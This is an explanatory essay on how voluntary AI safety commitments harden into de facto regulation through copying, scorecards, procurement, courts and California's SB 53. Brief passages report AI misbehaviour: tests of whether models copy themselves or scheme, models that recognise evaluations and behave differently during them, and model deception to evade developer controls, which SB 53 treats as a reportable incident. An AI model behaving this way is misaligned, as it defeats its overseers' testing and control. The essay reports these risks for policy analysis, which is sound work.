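# How voluntary AI commitments become shared tests, common standards and market expectations that work like regulation

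## What voluntary AI commitments are and how they can bind

A voluntary AI commitment is a company's public promise, not required by law, about how it will build, test or release artificial intelligence. Most companies that make these promises are frontier developers, firms such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google that train AI models among the most capable in the world. Since 2023 these firms have promised to test their models for dangerous abilities, publish what they find, let governments examine models before release and, most recently, hire outside auditors. They made several of the best-known promises at the request of governments that had no law on the subject.

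A company can usually drop such a promise without breaking any law. In February 2026, Anthropic removed a promise to pause development if safety measures were inadequate from its policy on dangerous models, the first such policy any company had published. But company policies of this kind have also informed binding rules in the European Union, California and New York, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). Hardening is the process by which a non-binding rule gains checks and consequences for breaking it, in law or in practice. When a rule hardens enough without a statute, it becomes a de facto duty, which the law does not require but a company cannot skip without serious consequences.

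### Promises, standards, tests and laws

Voluntary commitments are a form of soft law, meaning written rules that people expect companies or states to follow but that carry no legal penalty of their own. One example is the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), which sixteen companies initially signed. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank et al., 2025) defines binding law, or hard law, as covering both statutes that legislatures pass and regulations that executives adopt. One of its examples is New York City's Local Law 144 of 2021, which bars employers from using an automated tool in employment decisions unless it has had an independent bias audit within one year of its use.

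A standard is an agreed way of doing something. *Taking Standards Seriously* (Mueller and Yoo, 2025) separates technical standards, which specify things like how two components connect or how to test a product for reliability, from management standards, which cover how an organisation runs itself. ISO/IEC 42001, which sets out how an organisation should manage the AI systems it builds or uses, is a management standard. Committees write most standards by consensus, and nobody has to adopt them. A single firm's product can also become a de facto standard because so many people use it. Mueller and Yoo's example is CUDA, Nvidia's computing platform, which was once nearly indispensable for training advanced models. They distinguish standards from the many published lists of AI principles, such as fairness and transparency, because engineers can learn little from a principle alone about what to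 build. Commitments have the same problem, since nobody can check a promise to be "responsible".

An evaluation tests a model, while an audit checks whether a company has done what a rule or promise requires. For example, testers who measure how much a model would help a novice make a biological weapon are running an evaluation, called a dangerous-capability evaluation because the potential harm is severe. An outsider who checks whether the developer ran that test and acted on the result is performing an audit. Auditors often judge the developer against its own safety framework, which is its published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it does if it finds them. Holden Karnofsky, a writer on AI risk, described the general form of such policies as an "if-then commitment": if a model has capability X, the developer must have safeguard Y in place.

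### Degrees of softness

Political scientists who study international agreements grade them on three scales rather than sorting them into law and non-law. The scales are obligation (how strictly the agreement binds the parties), precision (how exactly the wording fixes what they must do) and delegation (how far a third party interprets and applies it). Hard law scores high on all three, while soft law falls short on at least one. An agreement can change on one scale without changing on the others.

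In the July 2023 pledges to the White House, reproduced in AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*, seven AI companies made a fairly precise promise to conduct internal and external security testing before release. Delegation was weak. The Associated Press noted at the time, in PBS's *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (2023), that the pledges did not spell out who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable. The White House accord of 29 September 2026 delegates more on paper, because it names outside evaluators and independent board oversight. It is not legally binding, though President Trump called it "morally binding", as Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. In December the signers added deadlines, which made the accord more precise but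 created no legal obligation. The companies must hire auditors by 31 December, but there is no date by which the auditors must finish, as Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

Negotiators often choose soft rules on purpose because they are easier to agree on. Where the parties mainly need to coordinate, a clear common rule may be enough without any penalty. Soft rules are also easier to change, which helps when nobody knows whether a rule will still make sense in two years. Peter Wildeford, an AI policy analyst, applies this argument to AI in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, a post from the Paris AI summit of February 2025. He argues that legislators would have to anticipate harms that researchers do not yet understand well, and that testing a rule with willing companies gives legislators evidence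 that it is workable before they impose it on everyone.

The problem is that companies can change their own commitments alone. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), a comparison of AI governance regimes, rates the commitments of frontier developers as "failing" on four of six dimensions and "strained" on the other two. Its main criticism is that the companies define safety, test themselves against their own definition, interpret the results and revise the commitments without outside involvement. It also acknowledges that these companies have invested more in safety infrastructure than any law required. Mueller and Yoo are much more hopeful about non-binding rules, but they are defending standards that many parties write in an open process. Their argument applies to a company's own commitments only to the extent that outsiders have some say in how those commitments are worded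 or checked.

### The main commitments, 2023 to 2026

- July 2023: seven US companies promise the White House to test their AI systems, partly through independent experts, before release.
- September 2023: Anthropic publishes its Responsible Scaling Policy, the first safety framework.
- September 2023: Canada issues a voluntary code of conduct on advanced generative AI, one of the parallel efforts that *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) surveys.
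- November 2023: at the Bletchley Park summit in Britain, four major developers agree to open their models to testing before deployment.
- May 2024: sixteen companies from North America, Europe, Asia and the Middle East sign the Seoul commitments, and more join by February 2025.
- February 2025: Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and the Emirati firm G42 put out frameworks around the Paris summit.
- July 2025: the European Union publishes its Code of Practice, a voluntary route for makers of general-purpose AI to meet their duties under the AI Act.
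- February 2026: Anthropic withdraws its promise to pause.
- June 2026: a US executive order provides for a voluntary framework under which the government reviews frontier models.
- September 2026: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI sign the White House accord, also known as the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", the name that Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, uses.
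- December 2026: the six signers, with SpaceX now in xAI's place, accept dates for auditors, internal safety teams and control standards.

### Five routes by which a promise gains force

Rivals may copy a company's commitment. The cluster of frameworks in February 2025 is an obvious example. Once most large developers have a framework, a developer without one has to explain why. Copying can also lower standards, because when one company weakens its own, the others have a commercial reason to follow.

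Governments and outside researchers can measure whether companies keep their commitments. A government can set up an AI institute to test advanced models and develop test methods, and researchers can score companies against their own words, as *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* did with the 2023 pledges. Measurement depends on access, which three of the four Bletchley developers had yet to provide in April 2024, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*. It also depends on a public text to measure against. On 9 September 2026, three months after the executive order, advocates were still asking the president to release the voluntary framework, in ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*.

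Laws can build on voluntary commitments. Legislators can require every developer to publish the kind of safety framework some already publish, or treat compliance with a voluntary code as evidence of compliance with a statute. Wildeford describes a common sequence in which one firm's internal policy becomes a joint pledge with government, then industry best practice, and then a binding rule if too few firms follow the practice.

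Buyers, insurers or investors may ask for a voluntary measure such as an audit. Faveri and colleagues class government procurement under the "power of the purse", which works through incentives rather than the mandates used in legislation. If a ministry buys only audited models, any company that wants the contract must have its model audited. An insurer could similarly charge unaudited firms more. Basu reports that Anthropic's leaked prospectus for a stock-market listing warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Such a warning gives prospective shareholders good reason to ask what the company has promised to do about the risk, and whether it is keeping that promise.

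Courts and consumer agencies may hold a company to its voluntary commitments. In a negligence suit, a court asks whether the defendant took reasonable care, and judges often look at what similar companies do. Wildeford concludes that a safety practice that began as a voluntary promise can become the standard for judging carelessness once it is common and experts endorse it. Courts could then apply that standard to a company that never signed anything. Consumer law instead depends on the company's own statements, so an agency can treat a public safety claim as deceptive if the company does not live up to it.

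### What the company weighs

A simple inequality shows what these routes do to a company's choice. Let C be the cost of complying, p the chance that someone discovers a breach, L the loss to the company if that happens, and B the business it gains by complying. Keeping the promise is worth B − C to the company. Breaking it is worth −pL, the expected loss. The company therefore does better by complying when

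C < pL + B.

In an example with invented numbers, in millions of dollars, thorough testing of a new model costs C = 20. A breach has a one-in-ten chance of coming to light (p = 0.1) and would then cost the company L = 50. If no customer cares about the testing, B = 0 and the right-hand side is 0.1 × 50 = 5. Since 20 is more than 5, the company skips the tests. If a large customer will sign only with developers that run them, so that B = 40, the right-hand side becomes 45 and the company complies, although its chance of getting caught has not changed.

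Without that customer, the promise would hold only if p rose above 0.4 or L rose above 200. Testers and auditors mainly affect p, while courts and laws with fines affect L. Rivals affect C, because the cost of careful testing includes what a company loses to competitors that skip it. That loss shrinks if everyone tests carefully. Wildeford compares this to a prisoner's dilemma, in which every firm would be better off if all were careful but each gains by cutting corners.

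Companies can also comply just for show, an option the inequality leaves out. Jonas Schuett, a researcher on AI governance, has argued that frontier developers need internal audit teams partly because pausing development is so expensive that it creates strong incentives for superficial compliance. The invented example can illustrate this. Suppose a token test costs only 2 and satisfies the customer unless someone exposes it, in which case the company loses both the contract and the 50. Real compliance yields 40 − 20 = 20. With a 10 percent chance of exposure, the token test yields 0.9 × 40 − 2 − 5 = 29. Honest testing yields more only when the chance of exposure is above 20 percent. A customer's demand for testing is therefore not enough to secure real compliance if the customer cannot tell a real test from a fake one.

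A company can also rewrite its promise. Amending a policy in public doesn't breach it, so the company avoids the penalty for a breach and is restrained only by how customers, governments or its own staff respond. L is also limited because it counts only the company's loss, and a company cannot lose much more than it is worth. This matters for the AI industry in particular because the accidents that safety frameworks are meant to prevent could cause far larger losses for other people. A precaution can therefore be clearly worth taking for society but not for the company.

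### When a commitment works like regulation

A voluntary commitment works like regulation when it passes a four-part test:

1. Outsiders expect a definite act from the company.
2. Someone checks whether the company has done it.
3. Failure costs the company something.
4. Opting out is hard.

The first two parts correspond roughly to precision and delegation. The last two replace legal obligation with its practical effects, so a promise can pass without a statute behind it. A promise to "hire an external auditor by 31 December" specifies a definite act, unlike a promise to "adopt robust controls". The checker need not be a government, but the company should not be able to simply overrule it. The cost can be a fine, a lost contract or a lost lawsuit, as long as it is large enough to matter in the inequality. Bad press counts only if it leads to a cost of this kind.

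The fourth part, whether a company can opt out, is the easiest to overlook. A company may face close checks and real penalties under a scheme that it was free not to join and can leave next month. Employers who use automated hiring tools in New York City can't opt out of the city's hiring rule this way. A voluntary scheme comes close to being this binding only when leaving is expensive, for instance because every large customer demands membership or because a court would hold a non-member to the same standard of care.

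Each part of the test is a matter of degree. The Bletchley promise named a fairly definite act, and the government testers waiting for access were well placed to notice when they didn't get it, but there was no set penalty for failing to provide it. The test measures how strongly a commitment binds, not whether it is a good one. A commitment can pass all four parts and leave the public no safer if the evaluation everyone expects misses the dangerous capability.

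## Published safety reports, first pledged at the White House in 2023

In July 2023 seven companies made eight promises to the Biden White House. The sixth was to publish a report on each significant new model. Outsiders can check that promise more easily than the other seven, because they only have to look for the report and read it. The largest developers now routinely publish such reports, although some reports have come late and the companies decide most of their contents.

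### What the companies promised

The first signers were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI joined in September 2023, and Apple in July 2024. The White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), the September text, calls for each report to include the company's safety evaluations, any limitations that affect how people should use the model, the model's effects on societal risks such as bias, and the results of adversarial testing (red-teaming), in which testers try to make the model misbehave.

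The text is fairly precise for a three-page document, but a company could withhold results on dangerous capabilities if it thought publishing them irresponsible. The text also doesn't specify how much of a test's method to disclose. It sets no deadline, so a company that released a model in March and its report in April could argue that it had kept its word.

In July, the promise applied only to models "more powerful than the current industry frontier", which included GPT-4 and Claude 2. CNAS (2023), a think tank in Washington, noted that this left out any new model that merely matched GPT-4. The September text instead covered models more powerful than the signer's own most advanced model. This brought in companies well behind the frontier whenever they improved on their best model, but it still left out smaller and cheaper models. The signers intended to keep all eight promises only until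 regulations on substantially the same issues came into force.

### Scoring the promises

Two years after the first companies signed, Jennifer Wang of Brown University and three colleagues published the first comprehensive check in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* They broke the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators based on the wording of the text, and applied them to all 16 signers. A company earned a point only if documents it had published by the end of 2024 showed that it had done what the indicator described. Two of the researchers separately scored every company on every indicator and agreed on 76 percent of the 480 scores. The whole team settled the rest by discussion.

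OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and Apple lowest, at 13 percent, with an average of 53 percent. The July 2023 signers averaged 69.0 percent and the September group 44.6 percent. Both groups had had more than 15 months to publish, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices fitted the promises better. Membership of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for frontier developers, distinguishes high scorers from low scorers better than the date of signing does. Its six members took the top six places. Inflection, the only July signer outside the Forum, scored 37 percent.

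| Promise | Most definite act in the text | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Red-teaming | Test major new models, with help from independent experts | 35% |
| 2. Information sharing | Set up or join a forum on shared safety standards | 53% |
| 3. Model weight security | Limit access to staff who need it and run an insider-threat programme | 17% or 23% |
| 4. Outside reports of flaws | Offer bounties or prizes, or add AI to an existing bounty scheme | 34% |
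| 5. Marking AI-made audio and images | Add a watermark or record of origin and provide a detection tool | 92% |
| 6. Public reporting | Publish a report on each significant new model | 64% |
| 7. Research on societal risks | None (companies commit "generally" to aims such as protecting children) | 55% |
| 8. Society's greatest challenges | None (companies agree to support research and education) | 35% |

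Companies did not always score well on precisely worded promises. Half of them scored zero on the fourth promise, though it is about as concrete as any of the eight. The 92 percent score for marking AI-made content is inflated because companies that make no audio or image models passed automatically. The eight companies that do make them averaged 84 percent.

All 16 companies publicly reported what their models could do, which also helps market them. Only Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI earned the point for reporting safety evaluations. Even OpenAI lost two points in the public reporting category, for not reporting its flagship model's limitations or suitable uses.

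The lowest scores were for protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. A thief who copies the weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards. The paper gives an average of 17 percent in its summary and 22.9 percent in its results. The difference comes from Palantir's score, which is 0 percent in the text and 100 percent in the table of scores. None of the other companies scored above 67 percent, and ten of them scored zero.

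A score of zero means the researchers found no public evidence. Only the sixth promise committed the companies to publishing evidence of what they did, so some may have kept the other promises in private. This matters most for weight security, where a detailed description of the defences could help an attacker. Still, for each of the three security indicators, at least one company published enough to meet it, which suggests the others could disclose more.

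The method can also be too generous. Meta earned the point for protecting children by working with two child-safety organisations, although end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. All 16 companies passed the indicator on joining a forum because they belonged to the same government-run consortium. The scores also lack a baseline, so a company may have earned many of its points for things it would have done without promising anything.

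### How the system card became customary

Developers usually publish the promised report as a system card, which is released with a model and describes its abilities, test results and safeguards. The system card grew out of the model card, which Margaret Mitchell and colleagues, most of them at Google, proposed in 2019 as a short record of a model's intended uses and how well it performs for different groups of people. The White House pledge spread an existing practice, since OpenAI had published a system card for GPT-4 in March 2023, four months before the announcement.

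The GPT-4 card described how outside experts had tested whether the model would help with dangerous chemistry and cyberattacks. It also described a test of whether the model could acquire resources and copy itself. Developers have since reported on more subjects. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a scorecard from a nonprofit that works on large-scale technological risks, credits Anthropic with solid evaluations of whether its models can do AI research autonomously and whether they covertly pursue aims their developer did not intend (scheming).

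Longer cards don't necessarily let outsiders check the results. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) found that companies published a wide range of evaluations but often gave too little detail about their methods for anyone else to repeat the tests. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its test questions, so readers can't tell whether a model solved a problem or had already seen the answer.

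In 2025 Google was one of three companies that tested the custom of publishing safety reports. It released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March and published a model card about three weeks later, explaining the delay by saying that the first release had been experimental. Wildeford criticised the card as sparse and late. Google later published a longer technical report, but in August sixty British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing the company of breaking the promises it had made in Seoul.

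OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model. The White House promise covered GPT-4.1 if the "current" frontier in the July 2023 text meant the best models at that time, but probably not if it meant the best models on the day of release. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, pointed out that such commitments are voluntary, which leaves each company to decide when to publish a card. In May OpenAI opened a public web page with safety test results for its models, but it did not publish a card for GPT-4.1.

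The third company, xAI, had never signed the White House commitments. When it released Grok 4 in July without a model card, Boaz Barak of OpenAI and Samuel Marks of Anthropic publicly criticised it, and xAI published a card in August. The episode is better evidence that publishing model cards had become customary than anything the signers did, because researchers at rival firms expected a card from a company that had not made the White House promise. However, xAI had made other commitments in Seoul.

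The system card does well on the first two parts of the four-part test, because outsiders expect a definite act and notice quickly when a company doesn't perform it. The consequence of failure in these three cases was mostly criticism. Google and xAI responded to it, or at least published more afterwards, while OpenAI did not change its position on the card. Opting out has since become harder for large developers, because California's SB 53 requires them to publish a report with each new frontier model.

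### What newer scorecards show

Two of the researchers who scored the White House promises also work on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which rates companies on 100 indicators of openness about topics such as training data, safety tests and model use. The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40.7 in 2025. Some of that fall reflects changes to the index, because Wan and colleagues substantially revised the indicators and added companies such as xAI and Midjourney, which tied for last with 14 points.

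Other evidence points to a real decline. The Israeli developer AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power and energy used to train its model in 2024 but not in 2025, though it was one of the highest scorers. Meta lost 29 points, OpenAI 14 and Anthropic 5.

IBM scored 95, the highest mark in the index's history, which shows that a large company can disclose extensively. The five Frontier Model Forum members in the index all finished in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that these companies want to avoid an embarrassing rank but gain little from a high one. In terms of the earlier inequality, a company gains little business by disclosing more than its rivals.

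The *AI Safety Index* tries to grade conduct as well as openness. For the summer 2026 edition, seven outside experts reviewed nine companies on 37 indicators. Anthropic received a C+ overall, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C each, and Meta a D+. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. Grades for information sharing were higher, with a B+ for Anthropic and a B− for both OpenAI and Google DeepMind. No company got higher than a D+ for existential safety, which covers a company's preparations for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities.

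Reviewers assign these grades using their own judgement, since the index sets no fixed weights for the indicators. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it relies mainly on what companies choose to disclose, cannot verify their claims and has difficulty telling poor transparency from poor practice. Some indicators also give companies credit for cooperation or opinion, such as answering the institute's own survey or endorsing a 2025 call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely.

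### The G7's common questionnaire

System cards are hard to compare partly because each company designs its own. The G7 governments tried a common format through their Hiroshima AI Process, launched under Japan's presidency in 2023. The process produced a voluntary code of conduct with 11 actions for developers of advanced AI, including risk testing and public reporting. Since February 2025 the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, has collected and published companies' reports on how they follow the code.

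Bogen, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *The HAIP Reporting Framework*, examined the first round. The original form had 39 questions in seven sections:

1. Identifying and evaluating risks
2. Managing risks and securing information
3. Reporting publicly on AI systems
4. Governance and handling of incidents
5. Marking AI-generated content
6. Research on safety and societal risks
7. Benefits to people and society

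The questions were open-ended and the answers had no page limit. Each organisation could choose whether to describe a particular model or the whole company.

Twenty-five organisations filed reports in the first round, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon. Bogen and colleagues list page counts for 24 of them, ranging from 9 to 60. Microsoft's report was the longest. Anthropic's had 10 pages, and the one from Fayston Preparatory School in South Korea had 14.

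By the end of November 2026 the OECD had published another 35 reports, including new ones from OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. SoftBank had not filed since April 2025, although the OECD asks for an update every year. Neither Meta nor xAI had filed anything by June 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute. The French developer Mistral was among more than 50 organisations that pledged in May to complete a revised form (OECD, 2026), but it had no published report six months later.

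The first round of reports gives little support for the OECD's statement, in its announcement of the revised form, that participants provide "comparable information on their AI practices" (OECD, 2026). Of the 24 reports that Bogen and colleagues reviewed, 13 described company-wide practices, 10 mixed these with details of specific models, and one focused on models. Many questions took the form "Does your organization do X?", which a company can answer by saying it has a policy. Few companies gave figures such as error rates, and most did not distinguish current practices from planned ones.

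Large developers often linked to their own system cards and policies instead of answering in full. Companies can change those pages after filing, which makes it hard to compare answers from year to year. The revised form has separate questions for model developers, application developers and organisations that use AI made by others. This should make companies with similar roles easier to compare, but it doesn't make their answers easier to verify.

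Under the rules in the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, staff check that the organisation filing a report is based in an eligible country, has answered every question and has provided working links. They do not assess the substance of its answers. The OECD may remove an organisation from its public list if its conduct does not match its report, but the OECD does not look for mismatches, so removal depends on a journalist, researcher or employee finding one.

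### Does publication make companies accountable?

*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* uses a definition of accountability with three conditions: outsiders can observe what a company does, a competent body can make the company justify it, and that body can impose consequences. US regulation of medical devices meets all three. The Food and Drug Administration reviews evidence before a device goes on sale, hears from public advisory committees and can withdraw authorisation. A system card gives outsiders some of the information they need, but it isn't backed by such a body.

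Supporters of publication can answer that other people use the information. Wang and colleagues could not have scored the White House promises without public documents, and they cite a similar index for technology and telecommunications companies as a precedent. A 2024 study of that index, based on interviews with 11 companies and 14 civil society groups, found that it gave social movements information to use in their campaigns. Requests for information can also lead companies to disclose more. When the Foundation Model Transparency Index requested standardised reports in 2024, every company it had also assessed in 2023 disclosed something new. Bogen and colleagues add that filling in the G7 form can help a company find gaps in its own procedures.

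All of this shows that outside pressure can improve disclosure, but it is weaker evidence that companies behave more safely as a result. IBM had the best transparency score in 2025, yet Wang and colleagues had given it zero for red-teaming, based on evidence up to the end of 2024. IBM may have tested in private or started since then, but a buyer who treated its transparency score as a safety rating would have overlooked whether it had done any red-teaming.

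Publication can discourage careful testing. A developer that publishes a worrying result from a difficult test invites criticism it could have avoided by not running the test. Scorecards reduce this incentive by counting missing results as failures. They work less well when a company publishes results from an easy test, especially if it leaves out the details that would show the test was easy.

Fuller disclosure would solve that problem only if the tests themselves were sound. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* argues that tests of frontier models are becoming less reliable, because recent models can recognise an evaluation and change their behaviour during it. A developer could publish everything it observed and still give readers a false picture of how the model behaves in use. An outside body with the power to demand answers would face the same difficulty unless it could also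 run better tests than the developer.

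## Company safety frameworks, from one firm's policy to state law

A safety framework, unlike a system card, commits a developer in advance to what it will do if a test finds something dangerous. In September 2023, only Anthropic had published one. By December 2025, twelve companies had done so, and California had passed a law that requires the largest developers to publish a framework and follow it.

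### From one policy to twelve

METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, introduced the idea in 2023, and Anthropic tried it out that September with its Responsible Scaling Policy. OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. The companies used different names for the parts, but METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) listed elements that all three frameworks shared.

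A few days after Google DeepMind published its framework, sixteen companies at the AI Seoul Summit promised to evaluate their models for severe risks and put the necessary safeguards in place. They also promised to publish frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. That deadline and pressure to keep up with rivals help explain why several companies published frameworks around the time of the Paris meeting.

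Four more companies later joined the Seoul commitments, for a total of twenty. Twelve of the twenty had frameworks by December 2025, when METR updated its comparison, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025): Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and Nvidia. METR's running index, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, lists six signers without a framework: 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, Zhipu and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi. IBM has only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung's framework covers AI that runs on its devices. The Seoul text set no penalty for missing the deadline, so these companies have faced few consequences beyond appearing on METR's list.

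### How a framework handles one threat

Eleven of the twelve frameworks cover biological or chemical weapons, so this threat is a good example of how a framework's parts fit together. A framework starts from a threat model, which is a plausible path from the AI model to a catastrophe. For example, someone with a little scientific training might want to produce a known pathogen but lack the practical knowledge. A model could fill that gap by explaining each step and diagnosing failed attempts. Meta's framework describes similar scenarios, such as small groups with low or moderate skill consistently carrying out complex laboratory procedures.

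The developer then sets a capability threshold, the level of ability at which this path becomes realistic enough to call for stronger protection. In the version of Anthropic's policy that METR compared, a model reached the first threshold if it could "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds, such as a science degree, to make or obtain a weapon and use it. It reached a second, higher threshold if it could substantially help state weapons programmes that had their own expert teams.

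Evaluations show whether a model has reached the threshold. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic ran trials to see how much the model helped novices, tested whether it could automate work involved in acquiring a pathogen, and scored it on a public biology benchmark. Testers need to use prompts, tools and repeated attempts to bring out the model's full ability, a process called elicitation. Otherwise a model can look safe because the testers tried less hard than an attacker would.

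If the model reaches the threshold, the developer has to strengthen its safeguards. Some safeguards protect the model's weights from theft. Others limit what users can get from the model once it is on the market, for instance by restricting who has access or making the model refuse certain requests.

The developer then decides whether to release the model. Under OpenAI's framework, the company cannot release a model that reaches the "High" threshold to users until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm. A model at the "Critical" threshold also needs safeguards during development. OpenAI judged that its deep research model, before any safeguards, was "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. In such a close case, the company itself decides whether the stronger safeguards apply.

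### What the twelve frameworks share

METR looked for nine elements in each framework. All twelve frameworks describe safeguards for deployed models, some form of accountability, and a process for updating the framework. Eleven cover the security of model weights. Nine set capability thresholds, nine specify when or how often the developer will run evaluations, and nine give conditions for stopping a deployment. Eight give conditions for halting development, and seven cover elicitation.

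The frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft contain all nine elements. Cohere's has four. Cohere and Nvidia focus more than the others on harms in particular uses, such as insecure code or unlawful discrimination.

These counts show only whether an element is present, so a weak version is treated the same as a strong one. Accountability gets twelve out of twelve partly because METR includes stated intentions to set up oversight. The low count for elicitation is more worrying because the later steps depend on elicitation. A developer that underestimates its model's capabilities may wrongly conclude that the model is below the threshold, and then the promised safeguards won't apply.

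Frameworks with the same parts can set very different standards, depending on how they word their thresholds. The biological thresholds that OpenAI, Amazon and xAI had in December 2025 are an example.

| | OpenAI ("High") | Amazon | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the company measures | Help with creating known biological or chemical threats | Expert-level instruction for reliably producing and deploying a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon | How often the model answers restricted biology and chemistry questions |
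| Who receives the help | A novice with basic relevant training | Someone who is not an expert in the subject | Not specified |
| Point of comparison | Tools available in 2021 | Other publicly available research or tools | None |
| The bar | "Meaningful" assistance | "Material uplift" | Fewer than 1 in 20 answered |

A new model might help a novice far more than anything available in 2021, but no more than a rival's public model. It would cross OpenAI's threshold but might not cross Amazon's, if the rival's model counts as a publicly available tool. Amazon's approach is defensible, since withholding help that people can get elsewhere prevents little harm. But if every company measured its models against those of its rivals, each release might add only a little to what was already public. The whole industry could then pass a dangerous level of ability without any company crossing its own threshold.

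xAI's number is easier to check than a word like "meaningful", but it measures how often the model refuses and leaves out how capable it is. A very capable model can pass as long as it refuses nearly all the restricted questions. The result also depends on the choice of questions, which xAI developed with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation.

### What California wrote into law

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. Its main duties fall on a "large frontier developer", a company with annual revenue above $500 million that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Such a company must write, publish, implement and comply with a "frontier AI framework". The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), lists ten subjects that the framework must cover, most of which the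 companies were already writing about.

| Subject | In company frameworks | What SB 53 requires |
|---|---|---|
| Thresholds | Anthropic upgrades its protections when a model reaches a capability threshold | Describe how the company defines and assesses thresholds for catastrophic risk |
| Safeguards | Amazon applies "appropriate safeguards" once a model crosses a threshold | Describe how it applies safeguards based on those assessments |
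| Release | OpenAI does not deploy a "High" model until it has sufficiently reduced the risk | Describe how it reviews risks and safeguards when deciding on release or extensive internal use |
| Weight security | Eleven of the twelve frameworks cover theft of weights | Describe its cybersecurity practices for unreleased weights |
| Outside oversight | Companies state intentions to involve boards or third parties | Describe how it uses third parties to assess risks and safeguards |
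| Updates | All twelve companies describe how they will revise their frameworks | Review the framework yearly and publish material changes, with reasons, within 30 days |

The companies promise in their texts to do certain things, while most of the law's clauses only require a description. The law doesn't set thresholds, specify tests, address elicitation or require a company to stop work. However, a large developer that "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework" faces a civil penalty. OpenAI's rule about "High" models, for example, began as a voluntary promise, but California's attorney general can now sue if OpenAI breaks that rule while it is in the company's framework.

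The first of the ten subjects could bring in outside rules. A developer must describe how it incorporates national and international standards and "industry-consensus best practices". It does not have to adopt any particular standard, but if a standards body agreed on a method for testing biological risk, the developer would have to explain how it handles such standards, which it could otherwise ignore.

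SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The harm must come from the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or evading control. The definition excludes risks from information that people can already find somewhere other than an AI model of this kind. A developer therefore can't dismiss a biological risk under the law because a rival's model already provides the same information, though it might be able to under a threshold like Amazon's.

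#### Reports and incidents

By the time it releases a new frontier model, a large developer must publish a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how much outside evaluators were involved. It can do this in a system card, a format developers had already adopted voluntarily, but the law adds a deadline that the White House pledge lacked. Developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of risks from models they use internally, every three months by default.

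A developer has 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the same office. The term covers four kinds of event:

- theft of model weights, or tampering with them, that leads to death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- deception by a model to get around its developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk

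If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must inform an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Incident reports are exempt from public records law, but from January 2027 the office must produce an annual summary without company names. The law also protects employees responsible for handling such incidents if they report serious dangers or violations.

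The office can allow developers to follow a federal rule on incidents instead of California's if the federal rule is at least as strict. Even a federal guidance document can qualify. A developer that chooses this option breaks California law if it fails to meet the federal standard, so nonbinding federal guidance could become enforceable in California. A bill in the Illinois General Assembly, separate from the one the state enacted, proposed a similar option for developers that agree to be bound by the safety requirements of the EU's code of practice.

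#### Penalties

The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue. Penalties cover breaches of the framework, missing documents, unreported incidents, and materially false or misleading statements about risk, unless the company made them reasonably and in good faith.

In the invented example used earlier, thorough testing cost $20 million. A single $1 million fine would not make that testing worth paying for, even if the state were certain to discover a breach. Several violations would cost more, and a public lawsuit could drive away customers. The fine alone is probably enough to make companies publish documents on time, which is cheap, but too small to make them run expensive tests.

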